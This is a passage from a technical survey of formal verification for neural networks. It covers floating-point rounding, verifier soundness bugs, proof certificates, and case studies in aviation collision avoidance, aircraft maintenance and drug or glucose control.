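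General-purpose software verifiers can analyze such code, but they perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the remaining 86%. About one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped.

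Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, so the figures may soon be out of date. For now, software verification suits small pieces of code. A function with a single float32 input doesn't need a verifier, because a computer can test all 4.3 billion inputs.

Some neural network verifiers also account for floating-point execution. Murray knew of only one other public tool, ERAN, that had handled networks of similar size. In its float32 mode, ERAN verified 90% of the test images for one of five image classifiers and at most 0.02% for each of the other four.

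### Adding a margin for rounding

An engineer can instead keep an ordinary verifier and make the property stricter. Suppose each score in the deployed program differs from the exact score by at most δ, for every input in the query. Property 3 for ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. This still holds after rounding if the exact score for "clear of conflict" exceeds some other exact score by more than 2δ. To check this, the engineer changes Y0 ≤ Y1 to Y0 ≤ Y1 + 2δ in the VNN-LIB file and does the same for the other three comparisons.

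The difficulty lies in finding δ. The largest difference in 10,000 test runs is only an estimate, because an untested input could produce a larger one. Murray derives a guaranteed bound E on the rounding error in the gap between two scores, and replaces the earlier inequality with

m > L × ε + E.

Murray also offers a less cautious version, which tightens E by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring some of the values. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust.

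| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32, worst-case bound | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
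| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The HIGGS network, with 28 numerical inputs, is the closest in form to a credit model or a controller. It lost 6.1 percentage points under the worst-case bound, but 1.3 with measurements. The CIFAR-10 network lost 27.2 points. The method certified nothing on any network with 16-bit arithmetic, but there was no loss with 64-bit arithmetic. For a small enough network, 64-bit arithmetic may therefore be the easiest remedy.

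Murray's method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, introduce no rounding of their own. It does not cover networks that use the sigmoid. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

A margin also doesn't work for every property. Monotonicity compares two inputs that may be arbitrarily close together, so their exact scores may be equal. The engineer can then prove only that the deployed score never falls by more than 2δ. If a bank reports credit scores in whole points, even a tiny fall can cross a rounding boundary and lower the applicant's reported score by a point.

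### Fixing the order and using whole numbers

Szász and colleagues discuss fixing the order of operations as another remedy. Developers can do this by running the network on a single processor core and preventing the compiler from rearranging the arithmetic. This would slow a large image network considerably, but an ACAS Xu network needs only about 13,000 multiplications, which a processor that does 100 million a second can finish in 0.13 milliseconds.

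If the verifier performs operations in the same order and at the same precision as the program, interval arithmetic also accounts for the program's rounding. For a + (b + c), it gives the interval [0, 8], which contains both the exact answer of 1 and the program's answer of 0. But most verifiers do not let the user specify an order, and a new compiler or chip may change the order the program uses. Even without a matching verifier, a fixed order makes tests repeatable and counterexamples easier to reproduce.

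Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in the available memory. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* recommends quantised networks for this reason. The engineer then has to verify the quantised network itself. After each layer, the program scales the sums back to 8 bits and rounds them, so the graph of each unit becomes a staircase with up to 256 steps instead of the two straight pieces of a ReLU.

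Modelling every step exactly gives the verifier many more cases to check. One alternative is to allow an error of half a step at each unit, which keeps the proof valid but loosens the bounds. Another is to translate the network into C for a software verifier, which limits the method to small networks. Murray also mentions methods that bound the difference between a network and its quantised version, but these assume that both compute in exact arithmetic. Some quantised programs still use floating point for a few operations, such as rescaling between layers, which need separate treatment.

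### Errors in the verifier

None of these remedies helps if the verifier has a bug. In a contest, a false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

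Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *SoundnessBench* to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks with 206 known violations that strong automated searches failed to find. A verifier is wrong if it reports a proof for a query that has one of these violations.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. The two tools share a software library, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, and its developers suspected the connection to the Gurobi optimiser but did not find the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could read the vision transformers.

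An engineer who checks a result with a second tool should therefore find out which libraries the two tools share. Comparing results from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have revealed the pooling error. PyRAT would have been a better second tool, and it also rounds its intervals outwards to allow for errors in its own arithmetic.

### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof may be hard to check because it can rest on millions of cases. A proof certificate records the verifier's reasoning in a form that a simpler, separate program can check, so the engineer has to trust only the checker. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such certificates for the verifier Marabou.

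Take the network from the proof by hand, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, and the claim that y never exceeds 1.5. Write p for the first ReLU's output and q for the second's. The certificate uses the same two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then p = x, and a lemma, or intermediate result, records that q = 0. Two equations remain:

y − p − q = 0 and p − x = 0.

Adding the equations gives y − x − q = 0. In a violation, y would be at least 1.5, while x is at most 1 and q is 0, so y − x − q would be at least 0.5. This contradicts the equation, so this case contains no violation. The certificate needs to store only the number that multiplies each equation before they are added, which is 1 for both equations here. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way.

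The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, there are multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The checker has to multiply, add and compare, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and numbers.

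A proof can be very large mainly because it needs a list of multipliers for each final case. Marabou's encoding of a network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs has about 600 equations, so a proof with a million final cases could contain 600 million multipliers, besides the lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) makes proofs smaller by removing lemmas that the final proof does not use. Depending on the benchmark, its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

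The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could have affected it as well. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement that computes exactly, and proves that the replacement's use of the Farkas lemma is correct. The paper leaves a complete proof of the checker, including its test that the cases cover every possibility, to later work. The new checker does not scale as well as the old one.

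Marabou's certificates apply to ReLU networks and, in principle, to other piecewise-linear networks, but they do not cover sigmoids or the attention layers of a transformer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach by using CORA to simplify a network, Marabou to verify the simpler version, and a separate proof to show that the simplification is valid. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) still lists support for more verifiers as an open challenge.

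A certificate also starts from the verifier's own list of equations. If Marabou misreads a layer in the ONNX file, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed program either, so the engineer still needs a margin for rounding error or a fixed order of operations.

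## Transport: collision avoidance, maintenance, landing and driving

Most published attempts to verify industrial transport systems come from aviation. Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers have tried to verify networks for collision avoidance and maintenance, in one case with a regulator. Most of these networks were prototypes, so the results have influenced designs more than approvals.

### The lookup table as the requirement

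Katz and colleagues proved most of their properties for the ACAS Xu networks, but left open whether following the networks' advisories keeps aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found encounters in which following the advisories ends in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, so a network can evidently satisfy a list of sensible properties and still fail to keep aircraft apart.

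An alternative is to treat the original lookup table as the requirement. The table is part of the accepted standard, so engineers who can show that a network always gives the table's advisory don't need to invent a separate list of properties. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took this approach because they thought the ten properties insufficient for certification. No trained network matches the table everywhere, so they kept the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. The construction has five steps:

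1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges are the values at which the table has entries.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that, for every point in the box, the network's advisory is on that list.
4. Copy the table entries for every box without a proof into a small store, the "safety net".
5. In flight, check whether the current reading falls in a stored box. If it does, use the table entry, and otherwise run the network.

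This design tolerates timeouts well because the engineer stores any box the verifier can't decide like a failed box, which takes only a few bytes of memory. Even a verifier that only propagates bounds is good enough, as long as it is sound.

Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a bound-propagation tool, which took about 15 minutes. They then ran two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly had not settled. This took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network design. In 87% of the boxes, all corners had the same advisory, so a proof meant the network could give only that advisory. In the others, the network could give any advisory found at a corner.

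The 304,000 boxes cover only a small part of the problem, because Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that they had already lost vertical separation. They argued that these speeds are the worst case most of the time. With variable speeds there would be about 37 billion boxes, roughly 120,000 times as many. At the same rate, DeepPoly would take about three years on one machine, and the complete verifiers would take more than 600 years. Today's verifiers are much faster, and the work is easy to divide among many machines, but nobody has published a proof for the whole space.

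Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the two best designs from the earlier work agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. They report network sizes of about 122 MB and 218 MB, with 162 kB and 39 kB of stored corrections. These sizes are hard to reconcile with other figures. Forty-five networks, each with 13,000 four-byte parameters, need about 2.4 MB, and Pagetti (2023), one of the developers, gave 3 MB in a later talk. The 2021 paper puts the stored boxes at about 4 kB in one passage. On any of these figures, the corrections are tiny and the whole system is far smaller than the 4 GB table.

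In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) then arranged this kind of evidence into an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. They based it on a draft aviation standard and described the result as their own free interpretation.

### A check at every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built the first public versions of such a system, which they call Safety Nets. They used two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS X: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They ran each network at every point of the table's grid, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

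| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

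(A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.) They trained the networks on all the grid points and tested them on the same points. The aim was for the networks to memorise these points, because the finished system moves every reading to the nearest grid point before it looks up the corrections or runs the network, so the network never receives a new input. Testing on the training data would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise that data and fail on new inputs.

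Christensen and colleagues claim that the result is "100% correct" across the grid. The claim is justified, and in one respect it is stronger than a verifier's proof. HCAS can receive only about 2.2 million different inputs and VCAS about 36.5 million. At the reported speeds, an engineer could run the finished program on every input in 43 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS. That check would run the compiled code on the actual processor, so it would include the rounding errors that most verifiers ignore, provided the program always gives the same answer for the same input. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes the same idea for the ACAS Xu networks, citing verifiers' slowness and vulnerability to rounding errors.

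However, a real intruder is almost never exactly on a grid point. The original tables deal with this by interpolating, which means blending the scores of neighbouring entries. Suppose the table has entries for two distances and the highest score wins, as it does in HCAS:

| Distance | Score for strong left | Score for clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 10 | 2 |
| 7,000 ft | 4 | 5 |

If the scores change linearly between the two grid points, they are equal at about 6,780 feet, so the original design orders a strong left turn at any shorter distance in this range. The Safety Net switches halfway between the grid points, at 6,000 feet. The two agree at both grid points, but for an intruder at 6,500 feet the Safety Net reports "clear of conflict" where the original design orders a strong left turn.

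The steps between grid entries can be large. HCAS has an entry every 9 degrees, so if an intruder is 40,000 feet away, rounding to the nearest entry can shift its apparent position sideways by about 3,100 feet. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can cause collisions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the grid and leave continuous regions for later work. The 2021 box method covers the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds. If a designer gave the network raw readings instead of rounded ones, the grid check would not cover those readings, and the box method would be necessary.

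The memory saving is less convincing, because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4 GiB table from a much larger system. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list that stores the advisory for each grid point in one byte would behave identically to the Safety Nets and use less memory, about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could shrink the VCAS system to 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would shrink the plain list to 17 MiB. A table with no network is therefore the best engineering choice for these two systems.

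A Safety Net might still save memory in the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. That depends on how often the network is right on the larger problem, which their experiments don't test. A shortage of memory has not kept ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, out of service, although they say that ACAS X can't run on current avionics. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa has been replacing the older system as fleets renew their equipment, and that Europe approved it in March 2025.

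### A network with a backup planner

Most collision avoidance networks have no complete table to use instead. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an engineer at the supplier Collins Aerospace, describes a network that Boeing had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in simulation. Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found one unintended behaviour, where the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

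The demonstration system also included a conventional backup planner. A runtime monitor predicted where each planner's route would take the aircraft and chose between them. Collins also tried the system with an intentionally defective network. In such a design, engineers can test the monitor in the specific situation where a counterexample shows the network failing. If the monitor switches to the backup in time, the network's mistake need not stop the project, though someone still has to show that the backup route is safe.

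### The remaining life of a bearing

The European regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace tested verification on a maintenance problem in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which published its report in April 2023. The convolutional network they used takes a window of successive sensor-based indicators and estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in aircraft equipment will last.

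According to EASA, the project examined stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. In aviation, as Cofer explains, stability concerns small disturbances around known data points, which verification researchers usually call local robustness. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work). For a bearing, stability means that a little sensor noise should not change an estimate from 200 hours to 400.

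*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) included monotonicity in the intended behaviour and applied it to how an indicator changes over the whole time window. For example, if vibration is a sign of wear, a steeper rise in vibration should not lead the network to predict a longer life for the equipment.

Ideally, such properties would hold for every possible window of readings. The available tools could not handle a check that large, so Kirov and colleagues replaced it with a set of local queries around the points in the test data. They used bound propagation to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. Neither method is complete, so some queries can remain unresolved. They left to future work how well the local results represent the whole input space, so even proving every local query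 would not establish the original requirement.

EASA concluded in 2023 that the methods needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. The contest benchmark on the remaining life of an aircraft part comes from this project, and the best tool now settles every query in it. Over a quarter of the answers are counterexamples. Contest queries are not a random sample of flights, so this share does not estimate how often the predictor would fail in service.

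Related work shows how easily a property can go wrong on paper. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, studied networks that predict the life of a turbine engine and the charge of a battery. They define monotonic decrease at a point x by a formula that begins "for every x′ there is a δ", followed by

if x ≤ x′ ≤ x + δ, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

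Every function satisfies this condition as written. For any x′ greater than x, δ can be chosen so small that x′ lies outside the range, and the condition then requires nothing. The formula has to begin "there is a δ > 0 such that for every x′". This is probably a writing error, but a verifier given the printed version would correctly report a proof for any network.

Pal and colleagues also suggest a measure that gives partial credit. Suppose the permitted range for an estimate is 95 to 105 hours and the verifier's bounds are 98 to 108. Under the strict measure, this is a failure. Under theirs, it scores 70%, because 7 of the 10 hours between the verifier's bounds fall within the permitted range. The score helps developers compare two versions of a network, but it does not mean that the estimate is acceptable 70% of the time, since the bounds may be loose and some values within them are more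 likely than others.

On-ground maintenance was a sensible place for a regulator to start because predictions currently supplement the normal maintenance programme, which limits the consequences of an error. According to the presentation *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, regulators do not yet recognise "certified credit" for such predictions. An airline therefore can't skip a required inspection just because a network predicts that the part will last.

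The same restriction limits the value of a proof, because verifying the network prevents little harm as long as the inspection takes place anyway. The proof becomes much more important if an airline asks to inspect less often because of the predictions. It would then have to cover estimates that are too long, which are the dangerous kind of error. ForMuLA did not lead to such a decision. EASA used it as input to MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning, and the report identifies formal methods that could provide evidence for some of the regulator's objectives.

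### Airbus and the stress on aircraft parts

Maintenance planners often assume that all aircraft of a type have had similar flight histories, and plan for the worst case. Airbus would like to calculate the fatigue of each aircraft separately, but the physical simulations take too much computing to run routinely. It has therefore trained surrogate networks, which imitate a simulation with a fraction of the computing.

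*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) checked research prototypes of such networks. Each predicts 81 stress values from 216 loads on the aircraft, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs and about 77,000 parameters. Airbus had previously tested stability by drawing random samples near a data point. Random sampling is a poor way to look for the worst combination of loads, because 216 loads that can each go up or down have more than 10⁶⁵ combinations of extremes alone.

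The property lets every load change by up to 5% at the same time. Each predicted stress f(x) may then change by at most

- 1, if |f(x)| is no greater than 10;
- 5% of |f(x)|, if it is greater than 10.

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie", after the shape of its graph. Oddly, the limits allow a stress of 10 to change by 1, but a stress of 10.1 to change by only about 0.5. The allowance doesn't return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Almost all the counterexamples were at stresses above 10.

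To save time, the team applied three methods in sequence to 1,000 test points. They first ran an adversarial attack, which changes the inputs step by step in the direction that moves the output most. If the attack found no violation, they tried to prove the property with bound propagation. They used a complete verifier based on the Gurobi optimiser for any points still undecided. The table gives the results for a network trained for 2 passes through the data and one trained for 500.

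| Step | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 counterexamples in 10.7 s | 448 counterexamples in 11.5 s |
| Bound propagation | 554 proofs in 2.0 s | 529 proofs in 1.9 s |
| Complete verifier | 4 proofs in 3.9 s | 23 proofs in 307 s |
| All three | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Complete verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The combination was 16 times as fast as the complete verifier for one network and more than three times as fast for the other. No query timed out, so every test point has a definite answer. The attack alone found all the violations, but the proofs were needed to confirm that it had missed none. These answers apply to the regions around 1,000 points, and Ducoffe and colleagues note that they do not establish stability over the whole input space.

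About 45% of the points were unstable, but some of this may be due to the property rather than the network. Suppose one load adds 100 to the stress in an aircraft part and another subtracts 60, giving 40. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 57 = 48, a change of 20%, so even a perfect simulation would violate the bow tie. Airbus could run the original simulation on the counterexamples to find out how many are errors of the network. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

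The results changed Airbus's development work. Longer training had not made the networks more stable, so the team began to include stability in the training. In *Robustness Verification*, a talk later that year, Ducoffe (2024) reported that about 40% of the outputs were problematic. The team added disturbed examples to the training data. For the five worst outputs, it also tried separate networks and certified training, which penalises a network for loose bounds, and reported that the success rate of attacks fell by 5–10%. Airbus says it is using such analyses to help improve the versions meant for service.

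### Cameras on the runway and the road

Camera networks are harder to verify because no table or simulation gives their developers the right answer for every image. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that the Swiss company Daedalean and the regulator EASA used visual landing guidance as the example in one joint project and traffic detection in the next. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II with appendix B* (2024) states that it creates no expectation of future certification.

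Landing is still easier to specify than driving, because a runway is a rectangle of known size in a known place. A runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres away appears about 86 pixels wide to a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view. If the network misjudges that width by one pixel, the estimated distance is wrong by about 1.2%, or 35 metres. An engineer who can accept a 5% error in distance can therefore set a precise condition on the network's output, requiring the width to be accurate to within four pixels.

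The input condition remains the problem, because allowing small changes to each pixel does not cover rain on the lens or a low sun. However, geometry can predict the runway's outline for every aircraft position, so the query can use position and heading as its inputs. A proof would then cover a continuous range of approaches, but only for idealised images. Flight tests would have to measure how much real images differ from them.

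Results from the annual contest show that this choice of inputs matters. The best tool of 2026 proved nearly every query about the aircraft taxiing controller, for which a few inputs replace the pixels of a camera image. No tool proved anything about the traffic sign networks, which take the pixels as input. The benchmark on the distance to a vehicle also replaces the pixels with a few inputs, and its results were a mixture of proofs and counterexamples.

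These networks take much smaller inputs and perform a simpler task than those in production cars. The traffic sign images are at most 64 by 64 pixels and are already cropped to the sign. A car with eight one-megapixel cameras supplies nearly 2,000 times as many values. Production software also has to find the sign, track it across images and combine data from several sensors.

Even much faster tools would not solve the problem of coverage. Eight cameras, each recording 30 images a second, produce 864,000 images in an hour of driving. Checking local robustness for all of them would take almost four years on one machine at 141 seconds per image, the average time limit in the 2026 contest. The result would apply only to those images and to others that differ from them by a few grey levels.

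A proof about single images also doesn't capture the danger of a missed detection, which depends on how long it lasts. A car on a motorway covers about a metre between one image and the next, so it brakes a metre late if the detector misses a pedestrian in only one image, but 30 metres late if the detector misses them for a full second. The requirement should therefore limit how long the detector can miss the same person, which involves the tracking software as well as the network.

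For road vehicles, verification is more useful for networks that receive distances and speeds which other software has already extracted from the images. One example is a network that decides when to brake for an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. An engineer could ask for proof that, at every speed in a stated range, the network always brakes when a stationary obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance at that speed plus a margin for delay. Such a proof would not help if the camera network failed to report the obstacle, but it would rule out one cause of a crash, and the engineers could then concentrate their road tests on perception.

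### Why some of these projects worked

The projects that produced useful results had an independent way to judge the network's answers. The collision avoidance project used the lookup table, Airbus used the stress simulation, and the bearing project used basic knowledge of how wear develops.

The number of inputs mattered less than it may seem. Airbus's networks have 216 inputs and the bearing networks have up to 800, compared with five for ACAS Xu. But each of these inputs is a physical quantity with known units and a plausible margin of error, so engineers could choose a meaningful perturbation. The networks are also small, with at most a few hundred thousand parameters. Cofer recommends starting with simple networks or with uses where failure has little impact.

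The projects differ most in what the engineers could do after a failed proof. In the box method, they store the table's answer, so the finished system doesn't contain the failure. In the Boeing demonstration, the backup planner can take over. Airbus has to retrain the network and run all the queries again, because fixing one output may damage another. A team that plans to use verification should decide how it will handle failed proofs before it starts, because a fallback lets it deploy a network with known faults, while a single serious counterexample can delay the whole project if there is no fallback.

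## Medicine: dosing, glucose control and imaging

In drug dosing, a pharmacological model predicts the concentration that follows any dose, so engineers can use it to work out which doses are too large without asking a doctor about each one. It serves the same purpose as the lookup table in collision avoidance. However, patients differ from the model and from one another, and imaging has no such model.

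### Vancomycert: an antibiotic controller with a proved upper limit

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe bacterial infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, cite a finding that 31.7% of patients in clinical practice had kidney damage. They trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours, and proved that in a simple model of the body its doses never raise the drug's concentration above a set limit, however long treatment lasts.

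The network has five inputs: the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, a single output for the dose, and about 9,100 parameters. The training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a rule-based program chose the doses.

The model treats the body as one container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

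C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a single peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. For a course of treatment, the model adds up the curves of all the doses.

The safety property of the whole system is that this sum stays at or below a limit, C_safe, at every moment and after any number of doses. A neural network verifier can't check that directly, because the property involves exponentials and unlimited time. Sirman and colleagues therefore derived a property of the network alone, which they call ψ:

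for every c from 0 to C_safe: c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe.

Here f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, and peak(D) is the highest concentration that a dose D would produce by itself. The peak is proportional to the dose, so ψ is a linear inequality. Take a patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, and a limit of 40 mg per litre (invented but plausible values). Each milligram adds 0.0155 mg/L at its peak, 2.6 hours after the dose, and ψ becomes

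dose in mg ≤ 64.6 × (40 − c).

At a concentration of 20 mg/L the network may give up to about 1,290 mg, and at 40 mg/L it may give nothing.

Induction extends the result for this single decision to the whole treatment. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. The interval between doses must be at least as long as the time to the peak, so every earlier dose has already peaked and its contribution can only fall. The new total therefore never exceeds the current concentration plus the new dose's peak, which ψ keeps within the limit. The concentration is still within the limit when the next dose is due, so the same argument applies to that dose. This avoids the growing bounds that make long closed loops hard to verify.

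Sirman and colleagues wrote ψ once, in the specification language Vehicle, which compiled it into queries for the verifier Marabou and exported it to the proof assistant Rocq. Marabou checks the network for every patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kg, with temperature and white blood cell count in stated ranges. Rocq handles the induction and the exponentials, for any valid values of kₐ, kₑ and V. Because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, the requirement had to be split in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the network has to satisfy a strict version of ψ, and in the last 1%, it has to output less than a tiny amount ε. The proof counts doses that small as zero, so a deployed program would have to round them down to zero too.

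### What the Vancomycert proof leaves open

Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the verifier or the export could therefore invalidate the theorem. They did not evaluate the network's clinical performance, because they built it only to show that a trained network can meet the specification. They also warn that training the network, finding a property like ψ and proving the theorem take a lot of time.

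The theorem covers only overdoses. A network that never gave more than a trace of vancomycin would satisfy it but leave every infection untreated. Preventing this would require a second property that sets a minimum dose for ill patients with little of the drug in their blood.

The published definitions also add up only the doses that the network gives, leaving out any drug already in the blood at the start. The same induction should cover that remainder, because it only declines. More seriously, the model assumes that patients swallow the drug. Hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues say that their method applies to any oral drug, which is a better description of the result than the name Vancomycert.

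A line of ordinary code could replace the verifier here, as it could for an insulin pump's maximum dose, by reducing any dose above 64.6 × (40 − c) to that limit. The property ψ would then hold for every network, and the Rocq theorem would apply without any Marabou queries. This makes the theorem the more valuable half of the work, because it shows that capping each dose is enough to protect the patient indefinitely. Verifying the network would still show that it never outputs a dose above the cap.

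With or without the cap, the guarantee depends on the patient's parameters. Rocq's proof holds for all of them, but Marabou has to check the network again for each new set. Each check uses a single volume V for all ages and weights, because a volume that varied with them would make ψ non-linear. If the patient in the example has a volume of 35 litres instead of 50, a dose of 1,290 mg at 20 mg/L takes the concentration to about 44 mg/L, above the limit. If the patient eliminates the drug half as fast as expected, the same dose takes it to about 39 mg/L. The blood test before the next dose would show the slow elimination, but an error in V causes harm before that test. An engineer could use the smallest plausible volume for everyone, but in this example that would cut the maximum dose by 30% for patients who may need the higher dose.

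### Networks that predict blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas reads a glucose sensor, predicts future glucose levels and adjusts an insulin pump. If glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the patient risks losing consciousness. Insulin takes about two hours to reach its full effect and can act for seven hours, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

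The most useful verification result in this field concerns glucose prediction. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) required that more insulin, all else equal, always lower the predicted glucose. They trained several networks on patient data from the at-home phase of a clinical trial and computed bounds on how the predictions respond to insulin. The networks trained in the ordinary way made accurate predictions but violated this requirement.

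This happens because patients take large doses of insulin just before meals, the meals raise their glucose, and the records often omit the meals, so a network can learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on such a network might treat dangerously low glucose with more insulin. Testing on further records from the same trial would not reveal the mistake, because they contain the same pattern. Kushner and colleagues also trained networks that satisfied the property and lost little accuracy.

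Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a wider set of requirements. Their network takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal values, 36 numbers in all, and predicts glucose at six points over the next 30 minutes. Its typical error was 3 mg/dL, well below their threshold of 12. But it violated every requirement when they used the full range of the data. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until the network met some of the requirements. The table shows some of the results for this network and a larger one.

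| Requirement | Glucose over the past hour, mg/dL | Hidden layers of 8 and 8 | Hidden layers of 128 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by at most 20 every 5 minutes | 130–180 | Proved | Proved |
| The same | 109–180 | Proved | Proved after 16 days |
| After insulin, the last prediction is at most 230 | 211–220 | Proved | Proved |
| After insulin, the last prediction is below 220 | 212–222 | Proved | Counterexample |
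| After a meal, the last prediction is above 200 | exactly 180 | Proved | Proved |
| The same | 180–183 | Counterexample | Proved |

These proofs provide little reassurance about dosing. The third row allows a prediction 10 mg/dL above the highest reading, so it doesn't show that insulin lowers glucose. Most of insulin's effect also takes longer than half an hour to appear. The counterexample in the last row may be reasonable behaviour, because readings that fall from 183 to 180 suggest a downward trend. Bagheri and colleagues conclude that physicians are needed to choose the thresholds. Kushner's property is easier to defend because it needs no threshold.

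### Keeping glucose in range overnight

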